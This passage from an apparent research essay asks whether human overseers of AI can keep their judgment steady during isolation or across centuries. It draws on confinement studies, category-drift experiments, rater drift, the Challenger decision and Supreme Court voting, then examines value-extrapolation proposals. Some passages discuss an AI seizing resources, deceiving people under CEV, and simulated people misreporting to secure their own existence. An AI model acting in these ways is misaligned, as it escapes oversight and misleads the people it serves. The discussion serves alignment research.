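The cases of Siffre and Flamini show that a person can complete a long stay alone and still be badly wrong about something as basic as how long it lasted. But both were exceptional people who wanted to do this, and two cases can't show how often solitude damages thinking.

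### Small crews and known endings

Crew studies are better controlled than stories from caves, but they are still tiny. All 14 people in Mars-500 and the two CHAPEA missions finished. If each had an independent 81% chance of finishing, all 14 would still finish about one time in 20, so the results are just compatible with a dropout rate of 19% per mission. At that rate, a person would have a 12% chance of completing ten such missions in a row.

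The space agencies also chose these people carefully, so their results may apply to overseers chosen just as carefully, but not to people in general. The Mars-500 crew was all male and received psychological support throughout.

Knowing the end date probably changed how people behaved. In the last 20 days of Mars-500, the men suddenly became more active and slept less, although their scheduled workload had not increased. The mission's managers put this down to excitement about getting out. An overseer with no end date would never feel that excitement, and might also find bad weeks harder to tolerate.

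Another difference is that both crews could exchange messages, though slowly, with people who had not been confined. The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another, but this contact also gave them someone outside the group who could disagree with them. Isolated groups may need such people to maintain their standards as much as their morale.

The biggest gap is in what researchers measured. Basner and colleagues say that the reaction test was their only measure of performance and that other abilities could have changed. The test measures whether someone notices a yellow counter, which is relevant to monitoring, but not whether they would still refuse an unfair request, recognise a bad plan or change their mind for good reasons.

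### What would a study of judgment measure?

A study of confined overseers could give them realistic AI actions to approve or refuse, including some planted harmful ones. Researchers would need new cases of equal difficulty for each test, and a comparison group of similar overseers living at home. They could then calculate sensitivity and criterion separately. If an overseer starts with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, about 80 harmful and 80 harmless cases at both the start and the end of the mission would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.5 in the criterion. A crew could judge that many in a few days, but making half the cases harmful might leave people unusually alert.

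Testing strategic judgment would require longer problems. Crew members could forecast events that outsiders can later check, or plan how to use scarce supplies in a simulation where some plans clearly work better than others. The researchers should record people's confidence as well as their accuracy, since an overseer who starts making more mistakes is safer if they also become less confident.

Moral judgment is harder to score because there may be no agreed answer. Researchers could mix a few old cases, slightly disguised, in with new ones. Repeating some within days would show how much a person's verdicts normally vary, and repeating others after months would show whether the verdicts had shifted in one direction by more than that normal variation. Outsiders could read the reasons for the early and late verdicts without knowing which came first. Before the mission, the crew could write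 down which changes in their views they would welcome and which would worry them, so that their later views would not be the only standard for judging the change.

The most revealing version would keep the end date secret from the crew, or compare crews who knew it with crews who didn't. An ethical study would have to let anyone leave at any time, as Mars-500 did, so it could not fully reproduce a post that an overseer cannot quit.

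## Do a person's standards and values shift over years?

Experiments on quick judgments show that people's standards can shift within an hour. Their values can also shift over a career, and some of the best evidence for this is the voting records of US Supreme Court justices. It is much harder to tell whether these shifts would ever stop in someone who kept judging for centuries.

### When bad cases become rare

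Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For one group that share stayed the same, and so did their answers. For the other group it gradually fell to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

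The researchers used the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this widening of a category as its members become rarer. The effect can be large. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the experiment with 60 younger and 60 older adults. Among younger adults whose blue dots became rare, the share who called a dot a third of the way along the range blue rose from 19% at first to 73% by the end.

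Levari and colleagues also tested ethical judgment by asking 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while students who kept seeing the original mix did not.

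Warnings and prizes didn't prevent the shift. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues told people in advance that blue dots would become less common. In another, they told some people to keep their answers consistent, and offered others $10 prizes for being among the five most consistent. People in every group still came to count more shades as blue. According to the researchers' statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller among people offered a prize than among people given neither the instruction nor the offer, so a larger prize might reduce it further. But they tested warnings and prizes only on coloured dots, and an ethics board might respond differently.

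The colour result has held up well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports it in two further experiments. It also reports that changing the mix of colours altered how similar they looked, even to people who were not sorting them into categories.

The moral result is less secure. Devine and colleagues found it in younger adults but not clearly in older ones, who averaged about 70. The older adults took about 2.4 seconds longer on each proposal, and in the dots task they were more inclined to repeat their previous answers. In the original experiments, the effect was also smallest for the ethics proposals, which people took longest to answer. An overseer who spends an hour on each decision may therefore be less vulnerable than these students.

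Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that people judging body size widened their categories for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that culture affects which categories move. They add that nobody knows whether the change lasts after the person leaves the task.

### Why rarity can push standards either way

People searching for rare targets, such as the airport screeners mentioned earlier, usually shift the other way and demand more evidence before reporting one. The difference seems to depend largely on whether people are told if their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged coloured dots with and without feedback after every answer. When blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, and people with feedback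 called fewer blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so the shift was in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

The researchers attribute this to people trying to behave similarly throughout a task, using whatever information they have. Someone without feedback notices that they keep answering "no" and starts saying "yes" more readily. Someone with feedback notices that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more cautious. A judge's earlier experience also matters. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just completed the version with feedback kept their strict standard when the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

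*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people became stricter when targets were rare, and more so when they received feedback after every answer. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat inflated. Caruso and colleagues also describe two realistic tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in which removing the feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably widen their categories. The blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, included experts as well as novices.

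An overseer is probably most likely to widen a category when its boundaries are vague and nobody can supply the right answer. Deciding whether an AI agent's action was fair fits that description better than checking whether it deleted a file.

### Overseeing an AI that improves

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a month and, after an update, the number of harmful ones falls from 100 to 10. The overseer has a d′ of 2 throughout. The table shows what they would flag if their criterion stayed neutral or if it fell or rose by an assumed 0.5.

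| Month | Criterion | Harmful actions caught | Total actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 84 of 100 | about 1,650 |
| After, same standard | 0 | 8 of 10 | about 1,590 |
| After, wider idea of harm | −0.5 | 9 of 10 | about 3,090 |
| After, stricter about evidence | 0.5 | 7 of 10 | about 670 |

The number of flags nearly doubles under the wider idea of harm, even though the agent has become much safer. A manager who watched only that number might cancel a successful update. If the developer also trained the agent on the overseer's verdicts, the agent would learn to avoid a growing range of harmless actions.

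Changing a standard isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who starts to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. People may also reasonably expect more of a better AI. But someone should make such a change deliberately and write it down, and the people in these experiments changed their standards even when they were trying not to.

### Exam markers and anchor cases

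Testing organisations have long had to deal with this kind of shift, because an essay's grade should not depend on when it is marked. They call a change in a marker's severity over time "rater drift". In 2000, Congdon and McQueen reported on 16 markers who had scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven working days. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

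Individuals' standards can drift without the whole group drifting. Leckie and Baird studied the markers of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds and found that individual markers' severity was unstable, but that there was no significant overall trend. Much of this movement cancels out across a large pool of markers, which can't happen with a single overseer.

The usual check is to slip in anchor cases, which are essays that a panel of experts has already scored. They look like any other essay, so the marker cannot treat them specially. Suppose a marker's scores on a six-point scale normally vary by about 0.7 points around their own standard. With 50 anchor essays at the start of the job and 50 at the end, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about

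0.7 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.14 points

A shift of 0.3 points, about twice that, would then usually stand out. Without anchors, a fall in the marker's average score could mean that later essays were worse. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress does the same across years by having current markers rescore essays from earlier tests.

An AI overseer could judge old agent actions mixed in with new ones in the same way. This works well as long as the old cases resemble the new ones. But once an agent gains abilities nobody imagined when the panel chose the anchors, an overseer could match every old verdict and still have no settled standard for most of the actions they now judge. And if the panel's verdicts were wrong, the anchors would help preserve the error.

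### Normalization of deviance

Standards can also loosen as bad cases become more common. When Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots, people's idea of blue narrowed. Similarly, an overseer whose AI slowly got worse might start to excuse borderline actions they would once have flagged.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a case of loosening standards in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They analysed the damage, concluded that a ring could survive much worse, and accepted the risk. More damage appeared on later flights, and each time the engineers and managers found reasons to widen the limits of what they considered acceptable.

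On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings in the boosters' joints from sealing. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning. A joint failed the next day, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this gradual acceptance "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, and each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one. Nobody compared the latest damage with the original expectation that there would be none. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

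The shuttle's 24 safe flights encouraged them, but a run that long would have happened about 38% of the time even if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster (0.96²⁴). An overseer who lets an AI agent read one file outside its permissions and sees no harm has similarly weak evidence that the next exception will be safe.

Vaughan studied a decision she knew had ended in disaster, so her account cannot show how often people accept a small anomaly and turn out to be right. Engineers learn partly by discovering that some of their early worries were excessive. Still, the case shows that a group of experts can lower a standard a long way without deciding to.

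### Supreme Court justices

US Supreme Court justices leave among the best records of people's judgments over decades, because they serve for as long as they like, vote publicly and give reasons. In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) examined the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. By their measure, 22 had drifted ideologically, although journalists and scholars had generally assumed that a justice's ideology hardly changes.

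| Direction of drift | Justices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Became more liberal | 12 | Blackmun, O'Connor, Souter |
| Became more conservative | 7 | Black, Frankfurter, Scalia |
| Moved in both directions | 3 | Burger, Douglas, Harlan |
| Stayed roughly stable | 4 | Breyer, Murphy, Stewart, Thomas |

The pace varied too. Earl Warren moved left in his first couple of terms and then stayed there. Anthony Kennedy's position levelled off in the early 1990s. David Souter began near the middle of the Court and kept moving left until he was close to its most liberal member. William Rehnquist became noticeably less conservative after 1985, though the press described him as a reliable conservative until he died.

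Some justices did not accept that they had changed. Harry Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, but by 1994 he had rejected the death penalty altogether. In between, he told a reporter that he did not think he had become more liberal. Hugo Black also denied that his philosophy had changed, although some of his admirers were embarrassed by how conservative he had become.

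Epstein and colleagues estimate that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her original views, she probably would not have cast the deciding vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. Presidents could predict their appointees' votes fairly well in the appointees' first term, but much less well within a decade.

A short trial period may not reveal where a judge will settle, though scholars disagree about how common this is. In *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Quinn and colleagues (2019) report that one scholar found most justices behaved less stably in their first year than in the rest of their careers, while others thought the problem was not general. Another group found signs of an adjustment period in about half the justices they studied.

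### Did the justices change, or did the cases?

A justice could vote for the liberal side more often because the Court started hearing different cases. Suppose positions run along a line, with higher numbers more conservative, and a justice sits at 1. Each case has a cut point halfway between the two possible outcomes. In the simplest version, justices above the cut point vote for the conservative outcome and those below it vote for the liberal one. If most cut points used to be near 0 and are now near 2, this justice will switch from mostly conservative to mostly liberal votes without changing their mind.

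Epstein and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the justices' positions and the cut points together. Several justices vote on each case, so if one starts to side with different colleagues, the model attributes the change to that justice. It also links justices who never served together. Warren served with William Brennan, who later served with Antonin Scalia, so Brennan's votes help place Warren and Scalia on the same scale.

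But if all the justices seem to move the same way by the same amount, the votes alone can't show whether the justices or the cases changed. The model assumes the cases did, so it would miss any drift the whole Court shared, such as one caused by a change in public opinion. A panel of AI overseers would also miss shared drift if its members compared their verdicts only with one another's. Anchor cases would help, because old cases keep their original cut points.

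The model also measures votes, which a justice can change without changing their values. Warren Burger's most liberal terms coincided with the only Democratic presidency of his tenure, and some researchers think that justices adapt their votes to the politicians in power. Other justices may have changed their votes because they learned something. Blackmun had seen more than twenty years of death penalty cases by 1994, and people who agree with his final view will probably call the change wisdom. Vote counts can't show whether they are right, and it is no easier to distinguish drift from legitimate learning in a digital mind.

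### Values, personality and ageing

Judges are an unusual group, but there is no obvious reason to think other people's values are more stable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists four common reasons why human values change: changes in physical condition, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Most people would want a long-serving overseer to respond to good arguments, but not to hunger or the wish to fit in.

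One of the longest studies of political attitudes began in the 1930s at Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont. Many students came from conservative families and became more liberal while they were there. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb and his colleagues contacted them again around 1960 and in 1984 and found most were still fairly liberal, so a few years in a close community had apparently changed their views for half a century. Newcomb thought the friends and husbands they chose afterwards helped maintain those views, so the stability may have depended as much on the people around the women as on the women themselves.

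Personality becomes more stable with age but never completely fixed. In 2000, Roberts and DelVecchio combined many studies that had tested the same people twice, about seven years apart on average. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.54 for people of college age and about 0.74 for people between 50 and 70. The correlation can be very weak over longer periods. Harris and colleagues found little relation between teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds and ratings of the same people at 77, made by the participants and people who knew them. Some of the apparent change may reflect the different raters.

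The ability to judge well also changes. The Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956, found that most mental abilities hold up on average until the sixties, though mental speed declines earlier and vocabulary lasts longer. Experience can make up for some of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues studied Americans' mistakes with loans and credit cards, such as paying avoidable fees, and found that people made the fewest at about 53. The study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, so differences between generations may account for part of the pattern.

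Ageing limits a human overseer's career to a few decades. It also limits the evidence, since no study of adult values can follow anyone for much more than 70 years.

### Groups that talk mostly to themselves

Group discussion can shift people's standards, because talking with others who already agree often makes their views more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In a 2005 experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Members also agreed more closely with one another afterwards, even when they gave their opinions privately.

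There are two common explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear support that side. People also like to be seen as good members of the group, so they move in the direction it admires. Both could affect overseers who started out slightly too trusting of an AI and talked only to one another.

Mixed groups can do much better. In 2019, *America in One Room* brought together more than 500 US voters for a long weekend. They received balanced briefing material, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts from different sides. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together.

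Even one dissenter can help people resist a group's wrong answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room had given it. When one other person answered correctly, people gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often.

These studies lasted hours or days, so they can't show what a closed group would believe after decades. Members of such a group would hear most of one another's arguments early on. Polarization might then slow for lack of new arguments, but correction might slow too, because dissenters would also have few new arguments to offer.

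### Two models of drift

This evidence is hard to extend to centuries. Suppose we measured one of an overseer's values on a scale where one unit is the typical spread of that value among people today. An overseer who moved by one unit would still seem fairly ordinary, but one who moved by ten would be unlike anyone alive.

In the first model, the value takes a random step each year, up or down, with a typical size of 0.1. The steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time:

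spread after t years = 0.1 × √t

This gives 1 unit after 100 years and 10 units after 10,000.

In the second model, the value takes the same random steps, but something also pulls it back by 5% of its distance from the starting point each year. If x is that distance, then

x next year = 0.95 × x this year + a random step

The further the value strays, the harder the pull, until the pull balances the random steps. The spread then levels off at

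0.1 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.32

| Time | Random steps only | Random steps with a 5% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 40 years | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 100 years | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 years | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 years | 10 | 0.32 |

After 10,000 years, the first overseer's values would probably be unrecognisable, while the second's would be about as close to the start as they were after 40 years. But a single career could easily fit both models. A shift of 0.4 units after 40 years, for example, would be almost equally likely under either. Measuring the value every year would help less than it might seem, because the pull in a typical year is only about 0.016 units and the random step is about six times as large.

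Researchers could do better by following many people. With perfect measurements of a few dozen forty-year careers, they could usually tell a pull of 5% a year, which gives a spread of 0.32, from no pull, which gives 0.63. They could not rule out a weaker pull. A pull of 0.1% a year would give a spread of 0.62 after 40 years, and it would take roughly 10,000 careers to reliably tell that from no pull. After 10,000 years, however, the spread would be about 2.2 units with the weak pull and 10 without it.

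The reverse mistake is also possible. A strong pull might keep an overseer's value near some centre while the centre itself moved steadily in one direction. Like the slowly rising criterion in the earlier example, that movement could be too small to notice over a career but enormous over 10,000 years.

Whether the centre moves depends on what pulls a person's standards toward it. Anchor cases or a written constitution can stay the same for centuries, although people may reinterpret them. Friends and colleagues change along with everyone else. If nine overseers each took independent random steps and were pulled only toward the group's average, they would keep agreeing with one another fairly well, but the average would typically wander by about 3.3 units in 10,000 years.

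## Which alignment proposals depend on a person thinking for centuries or more?

Drift too slow to notice in one career would matter a great deal in a plan that relied on human judgment for centuries. Two well-known proposals for giving an AI its goals depend on what people would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has time for. In a third, humanity would spend centuries or longer settling its values before doing anything irreversible. All three call for deliberation rather than monitoring, so drift threatens them more than lapses of attention do.

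| Proposal | Who deliberates | For how long | What has to stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 formalization | One emulated person, plus anyone they create | No limit | The person's sanity, their values and their commitment to the task |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nobody directly, since an AI predicts what people would want | No set period | The link between people's present wishes and the predicted ones |
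| The long reflection | Humanity, over many generations | Centuries to perhaps a million years | Human survival, open debate and the freedom to change course |

### Christiano's person in a box

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to state a goal in precise mathematics without first settling what is good. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the 2012 post, he explains that people facing a possible catastrophe can concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone on a more relaxed schedule. His definition works like this:

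1. Researchers record one person's brain in detail. The definition picks out a mathematical model, H, that explains the recordings and so behaves as the person would.
2. H gets an imaginary computer, T, with unlimited power. Christiano compares it to the programming language Python running with unlimited memory.
3. H thinks and runs programs for as long as they need. They can simulate colleagues, or whole worlds.
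4. H eventually outputs a single number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect U because H can take the AI's behaviour into account. For example, H might write a program that works out what the AI would do to the world, and then score the result. The AI can't change how H scores, but it can act in ways that lead to a higher score.

Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only needs to reason about what H would conclude, as people can already do in easy cases. Christiano argues that if we can tell that H would give a low score to a world full of torture, a capable AI should be able to tell too.

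One commenter found a gap in that argument. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that identifies the recordings but can't in practice be turned back into them. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still know that this person opposes torture, but an AI with only the definition could not work that out. Christiano suggests that an AI could use people's own understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to form a usable model of a person, even from the full recordings.

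The AI might also do harm before it has worked out what H wants. Other commenters worried that it would seize enormous resources to make the calculation. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* raises the related concern that this kind of AI seems to need superhuman power before it can solve its philosophical problems. It also points out that people can't easily test or debug a process they don't understand. These problems would remain even if H could think for a million years without trouble.

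Christiano considered some ways the process could break down. If H accidentally started a program that never finished, the whole process could hang, with catastrophic results. A simple safeguard would stop any program that needed more than, say, a million years. But H may eventually need to run longer programs, so the limit can't be permanent. Christiano says no complete safety net is possible.

Christiano and the commenters also discussed whether the AI could influence H. One commenter proposed that H's process take no input from the AI and that H avoid running a copy of the AI inside it. Christiano thought H might reasonably relax that rule once H was powerful enough to do so safely. H could then watch the AI reasoning about H before deciding how to score it.

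Christiano thought the result was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without obviously terrible consequences. He still advised against running an AI with these values. He considered the definition useful mainly because it was exact enough for people to make specific objections.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. An AI with this goal would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

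Extrapolated volition is fairly intuitive when applied to one person. If a patient asks the hospital's agent for a drug without knowing that they are allergic to it, the agent serves them better by refusing. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* extends this beyond missing facts to what someone would decide if they understood themselves better, had more self-control and had time to consider more arguments, as long as those arguments weren't "hacking my brain".

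CEV then combines these predictions across humanity and acts where people's wishes agree. No one has to actually think for centuries, and Yudkowsky set no length for the imagined reflection, so the AI has to decide how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suggested tracking how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. A patient would quickly understand why they didn't get the drug, but they might never understand a wish that their predicted self reached after 1,000 years of argument, in which case they couldn't tell whether the prediction had gone wrong.

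A lot depends on the exception for brain-hacking arguments. Some cases clearly fall under it, such as a pattern of flashing lights that makes people believe anything. An emotional speech is harder to classify, because it can change someone's values by helping them notice suffering they had ignored or by exploiting their fears. To tell the two apart, the AI would already need a view about which changes count as improvements.

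*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the assumption that people would eventually agree, and denies that our complicated, culturally learned ethics rest on a shared human core. If that's right, people from different cultures could learn every fact, hear every argument and still want different things. CEV might then do very little, rather than something terrible, since it is supposed to act only where people's wishes agree.

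*Position* (2026) instead criticises CEV for letting predicted wishes override everything else. If the AI concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception, it would deceive people. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no predicted wish could override. It would leave questions above that floor to a plurality of views instead of guessing humanity's final values.

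A floor like this is practical because people can check an AI's accuracy and competence today, without waiting for anyone to finish reflecting. But it also fixes part of the answer in advance, because it would rule out a particular deception even if people would eventually approve of it for good reasons. That drawback seems acceptable when nobody can verify what people would eventually approve of.

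People might also resist having their views extrapolated. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the competition for status around them, and that this competition may make many of them want to keep further reflection from changing their views. An AI that respected that wish would extrapolate their views very little. If it ignored the wish, it would give them values produced by a process they had rejected.

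### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should think for a long time before it makes choices it can't undo, such as how to settle other star systems. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts this long reflection after humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. Suggested lengths range from centuries to about a million years.

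The long reflection doesn't require any individual to think for centuries. People could take part for an ordinary lifetime and pass their arguments on, as philosophers and scientists do now, which avoids most worries about exhaustion and madness. But a society's values can still drift even if each member's values hardly change, because every generation starts from slightly different views.

The conditions that allow the debate would also have to last. If one group took power in year 200 and banned dissent, the remaining centuries would add little. An AI could support the debate without knowing what humanity will eventually value, but it would have to protect people from catastrophe without steering their argument. That is hard if they use the same AI for information and advice.

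MacAskill has since become more cautious. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he considers a full long reflection unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't expect most people to converge on the right moral view even in fairly good conditions. They put more hope in bargaining between people who still disagree.

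### Would the person in the box break down?

Christiano's post began with an informal example of someone thinking about a question for 100 years. One commenter imagined a person kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of their life on an easy moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The person might become resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. An emulation of them would presumably feel the same way.

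Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably use it to create an extremely pleasant place to work. H could also create a community from copies of themselves, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds.

That could relieve the loneliness, but only once H had built it. At first H is alone with a computer of unlimited power and doesn't know how to write a program that simulates a person. If working that out took two years, H would have been alone for longer than Beatriz Flamini, who badly lost track of time in her cave. Another commenter pointed out that if H searched for companions by simulating whole histories of Earth, the search would create terrible suffering, so a decent person would refuse to do it.

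The pleasant environment could also tempt H to procrastinate. H might start by creating an attractive companion, then keep finding reasons to put off the work. With no deadline, H could put it off forever, and the definition would never produce a number. A commenter also pointed out that H's early choices would shape all the later ones, so small differences at the start might lead to very different values. Someone else thought it was far too hard for one person to organise a productive society while keeping their own values and those of its members from drifting.

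Whether people would break down, procrastinate or drift in these conditions is an empirical question. Most members of the confined crews coped, which gives some support to Christiano's reply. But the crews had a schedule, an end date and mission control, and H would have none of these without creating them.

A thinker who never got tired, lonely or distracted would escape most of these problems but might still be bad at the task. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old, whose judgment about political economy would probably be no better after long reflection. He thinks adults are different because they know to ask how they should approach a question. That may be true, but a much wiser being might see our confidence in it the way we see a four-year-old's confidence.

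### Small steps

Christiano's more general answer is that idealised people can improve their situation gradually. A person might first get enough sleep and remove any immediate danger, then decide, once rested, what to change next. Each version of the person approves the next step, so nobody has to trust an unfamiliar mind all at once.

Whether this works depends on how quickly people make mistakes and how quickly they repair them. Suppose H has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a serious mistake that affects everything they conclude afterwards. If no one ever repairs such mistakes, H has a 37% chance of avoiding them for 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding them for 10,000. Now suppose that, whenever H is under the influence of a mistake, they have a chance r each year of finding and undoing it. If m is the yearly chance of making one, the long-run chance that H is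 mistaken at any given time is

m / (m + r)

With m = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this is about 9%, and it stays there however long H continues. If r is 0.0001 instead, it is about 91%.

Christiano makes this point himself on Arbital, comparing reflection to computing with unreliable parts, where the important question is whether each correction introduces more errors than it fixes. His intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they make them by working very slowly, repeating each check in different ways, and asking beforehand whether reading an answer might mislead them. The design he describes there is related to HCH and uses sessions of a few days rather than one enormously long life.

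His intuition is more plausible for mistakes about facts than for changes in values. H can later correct a miscalculation of the weight of Mars because the evidence is still there. But if H stops caring about animals, they may see nothing to correct, so r could be close to zero for the changes that matter most.

Requiring each version of H to approve the next doesn't prevent this drift. Suppose each new version moves 0.01 units in the same direction, on the scale used earlier for drifting values, and every version approves any successor within 0.05 units of itself. Every step is approved, but after 1,000 steps H is ten units from the start and unlike anyone alive. The original H could keep a veto over later versions, but might then also block changes they would have welcomed if they had understood the reasons.

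A bad source of answers could meet Christiano's definition of considered judgment. Let J be a source of answers, and let Rᴶ be the answers a person would give after a few days' work if they could consult J. The definition requires that J = Rᴶ, which means further reflection changes nothing. If some answer were so persuasive, or so damaging, that anyone who read it would repeat it in reply to any question, a J that always gave that answer would also satisfy the equation. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely but says it becomes more plausible when people search through huge numbers of possible answers.

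*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes the broader criticism that, in some of Christiano's designs, the test for whether the process has reached its goal refers back to the process itself. It criticizes reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together, for the same reason.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, worries that people in an ideal environment could become badly twisted in ways nobody can yet predict, perhaps through social pressure within the group. A defender of indirect normativity replied that the people inside could anticipate this as well as we can. For example, they could quarantine one group while others examined its behaviour from outside. Armstrong was not convinced, because the people inside might think of the danger only after they had altered themselves. Including more people would make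 it more likely that someone noticed, but it would also give harmful social pressures more opportunity to develop.

Whether people would become twisted depends partly on their endurance, so experiments could provide some evidence. Armstrong also argues that if we can describe ways for the process to go wrong, "good" can't simply mean whatever the process produces. No experiment could settle that point. Reflection might still be the best available method for finding out what is good, but someone defending it as a method would want outside checks on the result.

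### Outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai compares people to machine-learning systems. Such systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and some inputs fool them completely. Dai suspects that people likewise behave sensibly only in a small and poorly understood range of situations. He calls these weaknesses "human safety problems".

H would face unfamiliar moral choices almost immediately, because their very powerful computer could create new minds. For example, a game running on it might accidentally evolve creatures that seem to be sentient, and H would have to decide whether it would be wrong to switch the game off. Ordinary moral instincts formed long before anyone could face that choice. Leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe option, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

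This objection applies even without fatigue, because a well-rested person could get the case wrong on the first day. More time could make errors more likely by exposing H to more strange situations and more arguments that are persuasive but wrong, or less likely if H learned to recognise them.

One researcher replied that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, for example in modern science. Dai accepted that careful reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, as they seem to in cults and conspiracy theories. Science also gets regular corrections from experiments, which questions of value mostly lack.

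Christiano agrees that some inputs make people behave badly, and that it is much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate someone's values. He and Dai disagree more about how urgent the problem is. Christiano replies that idealised people can stay in familiar conditions for as long as they like and face something strange only when they feel ready, whereas real people have to deal with whatever happens. Dai makes much the same case for idealised people.

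Some lessons seem to require unpleasant experiences. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. One researcher worried that idealised people, safe and comfortable, would judge such questions from too far away. Christiano replied that they could choose to have the experience if they thought it would improve their views, and the researcher accepted this. The idealised people would still face the hard task of deciding which experiences would teach them something and which would merely change them.

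### Knowing that you are hypothetical

Vladimir Slepnev objects that H may realize they are in a simulation and might then behave differently from the original person. This realization wouldn't take centuries, since an infinitely powerful computer is an obvious clue. Christiano had noticed a version of this problem, writing that he would probably change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation.

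Dai adds that H may be partly selfish. If people's considered values give extra weight to themselves, H could decide that the AI should benefit H and the other simulated people instead of the humans who built it. This could happen even if H were sane, tireless and perfectly faithful to their original values, because the original person cared most about "me", and for H that word refers to H.

Christiano accepts that idealisation may unavoidably break the person in ways like these. In a later version from 2021, he tried to avoid the problem by keeping the deliberation in ordinary life. The AI considers possible futures in which it protects real people, and predicts what those people would say about how things had gone. They can delegate judgments to people living slightly later, who can delegate in turn. Ideally, none of them could tell they were in an imagined future, because their lives would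 look just like those of the people who will really exist.

That removes the obvious clue, but it doesn't remove all selfishness. Suppose the people in one possible future become wiser and realise that something in their past was a terrible mistake. If they report it, the AI may choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a strong reason to say that everything is fine. Christiano acknowledged this problem and said it wasn't clear how to handle it.

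### More than one ideal self

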